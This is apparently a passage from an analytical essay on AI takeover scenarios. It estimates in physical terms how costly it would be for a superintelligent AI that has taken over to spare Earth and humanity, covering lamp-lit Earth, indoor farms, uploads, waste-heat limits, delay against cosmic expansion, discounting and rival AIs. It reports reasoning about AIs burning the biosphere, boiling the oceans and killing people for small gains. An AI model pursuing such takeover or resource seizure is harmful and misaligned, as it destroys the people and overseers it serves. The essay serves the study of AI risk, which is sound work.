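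Earth's orbit would also need managing if the lifted material ended up outside it. Moving half the Sun's mass there over many years would double the size of the orbit and carry Earth past Mars, although the distance would no longer affect Earth's light supply, which would come from lamps. If half the mass left within a few weeks, Earth could escape into interstellar space. It could stay warm there with its lamps and their fuel, but people would no longer see the Sun or the other planets, and the tides would be about a third weaker.

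### People without a biosphere

An AI that wanted to keep people alive but did not care about forests or oceans could provide much less energy. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky counts 100 watts per person, which comes to 800 gigawatts for everyone's bodies. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is about a thirtieth of a cent.

The 800 gigawatts are energy that people get from food, and growing the food takes far more. Lovat, Noor and Milo (2025), in *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations*, compared the electricity that indoor farms use with the food energy they produce. One commercial farm used about 10 kilowatt-hours to grow a kilogram of lettuce containing 0.1 kilowatt-hours of food energy. Across 19 studies, farms turned between 0.4 and 1.9 percent of their electricity into food energy, and Lovat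 and colleagues take 1 to 2 percent as typical of good current practice:

800 GW ÷ 0.02 = 40 TW

800 GW ÷ 0.01 = 80 TW

Feeding everyone this way would take two to four times the total power humanity used in 2013. Lovat and colleagues think future farms might reach about 10 percent efficiency, which would lower the power needed to 8 terawatts. Most of that gain would have to come from the plants and the way farms are run, because the best red LEDs already turn 81 percent of their electricity into light, and the best blue ones 93 percent.

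Staple crops are harder to grow efficiently than lettuce, since people eat only about half of a wheat plant. *Positive impact of hydroponics and artificial light on yield and quality* reports that wheat grown indoors had high yields and better bread-making quality than modern spring wheat grown in a field. It identifies the energy needed for light as the main commercial barrier, but that energy would be a tiny share of a swarm's output.

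If the AI took Earth apart, people would also need somewhere else to live. Scoggins and Kipping assume that a spacecraft carrying a whole civilisation would have a mass of 50 tonnes per person, based on the International Space Station. For eight billion people, that comes to 4 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, about as much as an asteroid 7 kilometres across. The station gets its food from Earth, so a self-sufficient habitat would be heavier. Even if soil, water and radiation shielding made it 100 times heavier, all the habitats together would have less than a hundred-millionth of Earth's mass.

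Adding the 18 terawatts that people used in 2013 for homes, transport and industry brings the total to about 60 to 100 terawatts, still less than 3 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. People could live comfortably on that, but they would lose every landscape on Earth and nearly every other species, and they would depend on the AI for air.

### Minds without bodies

The least complete substitute would keep only people's minds, by simulating each person's brain on a computer from a detailed scan. Nobody can make such an emulation, or upload, yet, and nobody knows how much computing it would take. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion equally efficient emulations would need 160 gigawatts. An emulation that needed more than 5 to 10 kilowatts would use more power than a living person fed from an indoor farm.

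Minds that were stored but not running would need almost no power. Suppose that a scan takes 10¹⁷ bits, about a thousand for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. The diamond memory that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could then hold everyone alive in

(8 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁷) ÷ (5 × 10²² bits per gram) ≈ 16,000 g

or 16 kilograms. A scan might need thousands of times more detail, but the diamond would still be a trivial amount of material.

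Ryan Greenblatt ranks these options in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as rough and speculative. Preserving Earth would take the largest share of an AI's resources, keeping people physically alive would take less, and keeping them only as uploads would take the least. He guesses less than a billionth for preserving Earth and perhaps a trillionth, or even less, for uploads. These are shares of everything AIs could eventually reach in space, and they mostly reflect how much each option would slow the AI's expansion, so they can't be compared with fractions of the Sun's output.

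People disagree about whether an upload counts as survival. Greenblatt counts it as a death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection. Someone who believes a copy is a different person would say that storing everyone in 16 kilograms of diamond does not save them.

An AI with a small preference for keeping humans alive may therefore not preserve Earth. Greenblatt notes that such an AI might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived in a shelter. A plain gap at Mercury's distance lets out almost seven billion times as much power as eight billion human bodies use, so an AI could easily be willing to use the energy needed to keep people alive but not to give up the energy needed to keep Earth habitable.

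## The cost of delay, and which total the cost is measured against

Protecting Earth could slow an AI's industrial growth. An AI that expands later ends up with less, because uncollected sunlight is lost and the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year. Several writers think the loss from delay is larger than the light or material the AI would leave to Earth.

### Guesses about the length of the delay

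In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that speed gives an AI a reason to spare nothing. Plants and animals contain energy, and an AI that burned them could think, design or build space probes a little faster. Soares argues that even a small speedup would let the probes get to more galaxies before they pass out of reach.

He recalls that burning the living things on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. On land this is about right. All life on Earth contains roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it would release about 2 × 10²² joules. That would power humanity for 30 years at the 2022 rate of energy use, but the Sun puts out as much in 50 microseconds. Burning the biosphere could therefore speed up an AI only near the start, before it had much larger sources of power.

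In a comment on Soares's essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the energy in the biosphere a "rounding error" and guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thinks that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and that keeping Earth liveable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. If AI progress were as abrupt as MIRI expects, which Christiano finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days. He considers industrial damage to Earth's climate more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere.

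Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, reaches a similar answer. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects this delay to account for most of the loss, which he guesses is less than a billionth of long-run resources.

Neither of them shows a calculation for the month. The physics of waste heat allows a rough check.

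### How much heat industry on Earth can give off

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much a planet warms when its inhabitants add a heat flux Q to the sunlight it absorbs:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1]

T₀ is the surface temperature without the added heat, about 288 kelvin for Earth, S is the sunlight at Earth's distance and A is Earth's reflectivity. Human energy use in 2022 was about 0.04 watts per square metre, too little to matter. Heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, is 3.4 watts per square metre, for which the formula gives a warming of 1.0 °C. A simpler estimate gives 0.7 °C, but it assumes that Earth absorbs all the sunlight that reaches it. Climate feedbacks, which the formula leaves out, would raise the warming to about 2 °C.

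Earth's tolerance for extra heat therefore limits how far industry on its surface can grow. The table starts from energy use in 2022, about 20 terawatts.

| What survives | Tolerable heat | Total power | Doublings from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's climate, within 1–2 °C | up to 3 W/m² | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ W | 6 |
| A biosphere with farming | about 10 W/m² | 5 × 10¹⁵ W | 8 |
| Open water at the surface | 24–50 W/m² | 1.2–2.6 × 10¹⁶ W | 9–10 |

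Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1 percent a year would make its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. An industry that doubled every year would do it in about ten years.

Solar panels on the ground heat Earth less than nuclear reactors do, because much of the sunlight they use would have warmed the planet anyway. They add heat mainly by being darker than what they cover. If Earth reflects 30 percent of sunlight and the panels reflect 10 percent, then by Balbi and Lingam's equation each watt that the panels absorb adds only

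(0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.22 W

of heat. That is a great advantage if the panels turn nearly all the light they absorb into useful power. At 25 percent efficiency, each useful watt still adds about 0.9 watts, hardly less than a watt from a reactor.

### From lost doublings to lost months

Once industry on Earth reaches the heat limit, further growth has to happen in space. An AI with no interest in Earth could go on growing on the ground, but not for very long. At around 50 extra watts per square metre a runaway greenhouse begins, and the AI's own machines start to overheat. Between 3 and 50 watts there are

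log₂(50 ÷ 3) ≈ 4 doublings

An AI that preserves today's climate has to make those four doublings in space. They are lost only to the extent that growth there is slower:

delay = 4 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth)

If industry doubles every month on Earth and every two months in space, the delay is four months. If it grows equally fast in both places, there is no delay.

Christiano's one-month delay would fit an industry that doubles every week on Earth and every two weeks in space. Most published forecasts are for slower growth. *The industrial explosion* argues that robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year, and that nanotechnology could eventually do so in days or weeks. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Damon Binder also estimates that an economy with free labour would double roughly every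 year, even with heavy regulation. If industry doubled every year on Earth and grew half as fast in space, the delay would be four years.

The AI could shorten the delay in several ways. If it aimed only to keep farming possible, it would have only about two doublings to make in space. It could also shade Earth. Blocking 10 percent of the sunlight would offset 24 watts per square metre of industrial heat and reduce the four doublings to less than one, but crops would get a tenth less light.

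The ocean could absorb a short burst of heat. Warming the top 400 metres by 1 °C takes about 6 × 10²³ joules. An industry that doubles every year has by any moment released about 1.4 years' worth of heat at its current power, so it could reach

6 × 10²³ J ÷ (1.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ W

before it had warmed the water by that much. This is nearly nine times the steady limit for today's climate, or three more doublings. The industry would then have to move or shut down, and it would have to mix the heat down through the water instead of leaving it at the surface.

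Starting early in space would probably reduce the delay most. The plan for dismantling Mercury begins with one square kilometre of solar panels, which an AI could deliver long before its industry on Earth was 75 times as large as humanity's in 2022. If its industry in space had overtaken its industry on Earth by then, the heat limit would hardly slow the AI.

Estimates of the delay from zero to a few years therefore seem defensible. A month is a reasonable guess for a fast-growing AI that plans ahead, but a cautious upper limit would be longer.

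### How much of the universe a delay loses

Distant galaxies are moving away from Earth at increasing speed. Most cosmologists attribute this acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. Nothing that leaves Earth now can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. The galaxies within that distance make up the reachable universe.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years and the number of galaxies inside it at about 20 billion. Measured on a grid that expands with space, the radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is

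3 ÷ (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The horizon distances in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) imply a radius of 16.7 billion light years and therefore almost the same rate.

| Delay | Fraction lost | Galaxies lost, on average | Same share of Arnault's fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 | 8 cents |
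| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3 | $2.60 |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | $31 |
| 10 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 30 | $310 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 3 million | $31 million |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to delays of two days to five and a half years, and his one-month delay is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Greenblatt's figure is also correct, since a delay of a full year loses less than a fifth of a billionth.

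Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives a looser limit. He argues that reducing the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent disaster, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. That implies a loss of less than

0.01 ÷ 10⁷ = 10⁻⁹

per year.

In absolute numbers, the same losses look enormous. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* reports that about 160 billion stars become unreachable each year, or 5,000 a second. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives, counting the people who could be simulated by computers powered by the stars of our local supercluster. Ord (2020) replies in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters, and that it is slow.

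Much of the apparent conflict between Soares and Christiano comes from whether the gain is measured in absolute or relative terms. A speedup of about four months gains an AI one extra galaxy on average. Soares is writing about an AI that is entirely indifferent to people, which would take the galaxy. Christiano is asking how much an AI would have to care about people to forgo it, and one galaxy out of 20 billion is very little to give up.

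### What could change the rate

The speed of the probes has little effect on the fraction of reachable galaxies lost with each year of delay. Probes that travel at half the speed of light can reach only an eighth as many galaxies as probes at the speed of light, but the radius of their reachable sphere also shrinks half as fast, so the fraction lost each year stays the same. Ord finds that this holds at any speed above about 2 percent of the speed of light.

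Dark energy is a larger uncertainty, because the calculation assumes that its density never changes. According to Ord, measurements agree with this to within about 10 percent, but galaxy surveys since 2024 have given hints that dark energy is weakening. If it weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, a probe could eventually reach any galaxy, even after a delay. If it grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving an AI less time to use any resources.

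Stars also burn fuel while nobody collects their light. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a year's delay wastes 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its remaining output. If every star were like the Sun and starlight were all an AI wanted, this waste would roughly double the yearly loss. But most stars are small and will burn for far longer, and an AI that could use their mass for energy would lose little from the wasted starlight. Ord mentions one possible method, dropping matter into a black hole, which turns 5.7 percent of the matter's mass into light.

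Other civilisations could raise the loss. If an alien civilisation is expanding towards us at nearly the speed of light, each year's delay moves the eventual border half a light year closer. With such neighbours on every side and a border one billion light years away, the yearly loss would be

3 × 0.5 ÷ 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about eight times the loss from cosmic expansion alone.

A delay on Earth or around the Sun also may not delay the probes by the same amount. The six hours in the title of *Eternity in six hours* is how long a full swarm would take to supply the energy for launching probes to every reachable galaxy. A swarm covering 1 percent of the Sun could supply that energy in 25 days, and Earth's climate needs little protection from the swarm until it reaches that size. The AI could send its probes first and then build the rest of the swarm in a way that keeps Earth habitable.

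The AI might also choose to wait so that it could improve its probes. Ord points out that a year's delay would be made up if it made the probes faster by even one part in 5 billion. If the AI spent a few years improving its designs, it could protect Earth during that time without any further loss.

### Three totals

So far the budget has mostly compared Earth's sunlight with the Sun's total output. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that an AI would also have the rest of the reachable universe, which makes Earth's sunlight around 10²⁰ times smaller as a share of its resources. Ord's figures support this, putting the combined output of the reachable stars at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, about 10²⁰ times the Sun's.

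Earth's share of the mass also shrinks when the total is the reachable universe. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains mass-energy equivalent to about 10⁵³ kilograms. Dark energy makes up 69 percent of that, and 98 percent of the rest is dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies. That leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms that an AI might plausibly use, and Earth's mass is 10⁻²⁶ of that.

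The table compares the main items with three different totals. The last column gives sunlight as a share of all reachable starlight, Earth's mass as a share of the usable matter, and delay as a share of the reachable galaxies.

| What the AI gives up | The Sun's light over five billion years | The solar system's mass-energy | The reachable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
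| Light through a plain gap at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Earth's mass | – | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Earth's sunlight and mass are fixed amounts, so they become a smaller share as the total grows. The loss from a delay grows with the total, because a delay postpones the AI's arrival at every galaxy. The first and last columns give nearly the same figures for delay because the Sun and the universe both change over billions of years, and one year is a similarly small fraction of both timescales.

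For an AI that wants the whole reachable universe, delay therefore outweighs everything else in the budget. Giving up all of Earth's sunlight costs it as much as a delay of

4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ years

which is less than a trillionth of a second. Leaving Earth's mass alone is equivalent to a delay of about 2 nanoseconds, and a plain gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance to one of about 25 nanoseconds. Even if every estimate of the delay is a thousand times too long, the lost time still matters far more than the light or the rock.

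### An AI that stays in the solar system

The order of the costs reverses for an AI that plans to use only the solar system and does not mind waiting. In the first column of the table, leaving Earth its sunlight is equivalent to a delay of 2.3 years, and leaving a plain gap at Mercury's distance is equivalent to a delay of about 70,000 years. A one-month delay matters very little. If the AI wants matter instead of light, delay matters even less, because the planets remain available and the Sun loses only 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass a year as light. Earth's mass then becomes the largest item, at 3 millionths of the solar system's mass, or a far larger share if the AI can mine only the planets.

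An AI that wanted to do one very large calculation might gain little from distant galaxies, even if it could reach them. Ord explains that computers could do far more with the same energy once the universe has cooled. He estimates that in 500 billion years a single galaxy might do about as much computing as a billion galaxies could if they had to send their results back before cosmic expansion separated them. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its 54 nearest companions together, so they will still be within reach then, and such an AI could wait millions of years at almost no loss.

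### An AI that discounts the future

Some agents value a resource less the later they get it. If an AI discounts the future by 1 percent a year, it loses 0.08 percent of everything it values when it is delayed by a month. That is over 50 million times the loss from cosmic expansion. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $140 million.

Greenblatt names this as one case in which a small wish to keep people alive might not be enough. In his notes for Redwood Research, he calls an AI effectively "impatient" if a month's delay costs it much more than one part in a million. The threshold corresponds to a discount rate of only

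10⁻⁶ × 12 = 0.0012% per year

An AI with that rate would value a resource arriving 58,000 years from now at half what it would be worth today. That is very patient by human standards, so an AI could be on the wrong side of the threshold and still seem patient. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less to gain from taking over, since much of the value would be lost to discounting before they finished, and would be more willing to make deals with people.

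Discounting also shrinks the total that an AI cares about. At 1 percent a year, even the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, is worth effectively nothing. If probes travel at nearly the speed of light, all the stars in reach are worth about as much as 100,000 stars the AI could use immediately. Earth's sunlight is then roughly 10⁻¹⁴ of the total, still far less than the share lost to a month's delay.

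Even an AI that never leaves the solar system cares more about time if it discounts enough. For a month's delay to cost it more than a plain gap at Mercury's distance, the discount rate has to exceed

1.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 12 ≈ 0.017% per year

### An AI with rivals

Competition can make even a perfectly patient AI hurry. Christiano points out that starting a few days earlier gains AIs as a group almost nothing in the long run, but an AI that starts a few days before the others can get a much larger share of the total. He thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

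Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect Earth, its rival becomes twice as large, and the AI that paused gets a third of the reachable universe instead of half. That loss of a sixth is about ten billion times the fraction that cosmic expansion puts out of reach in a month. If both AIs agree to pause together, each keeps its half and loses only 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of it to expansion.
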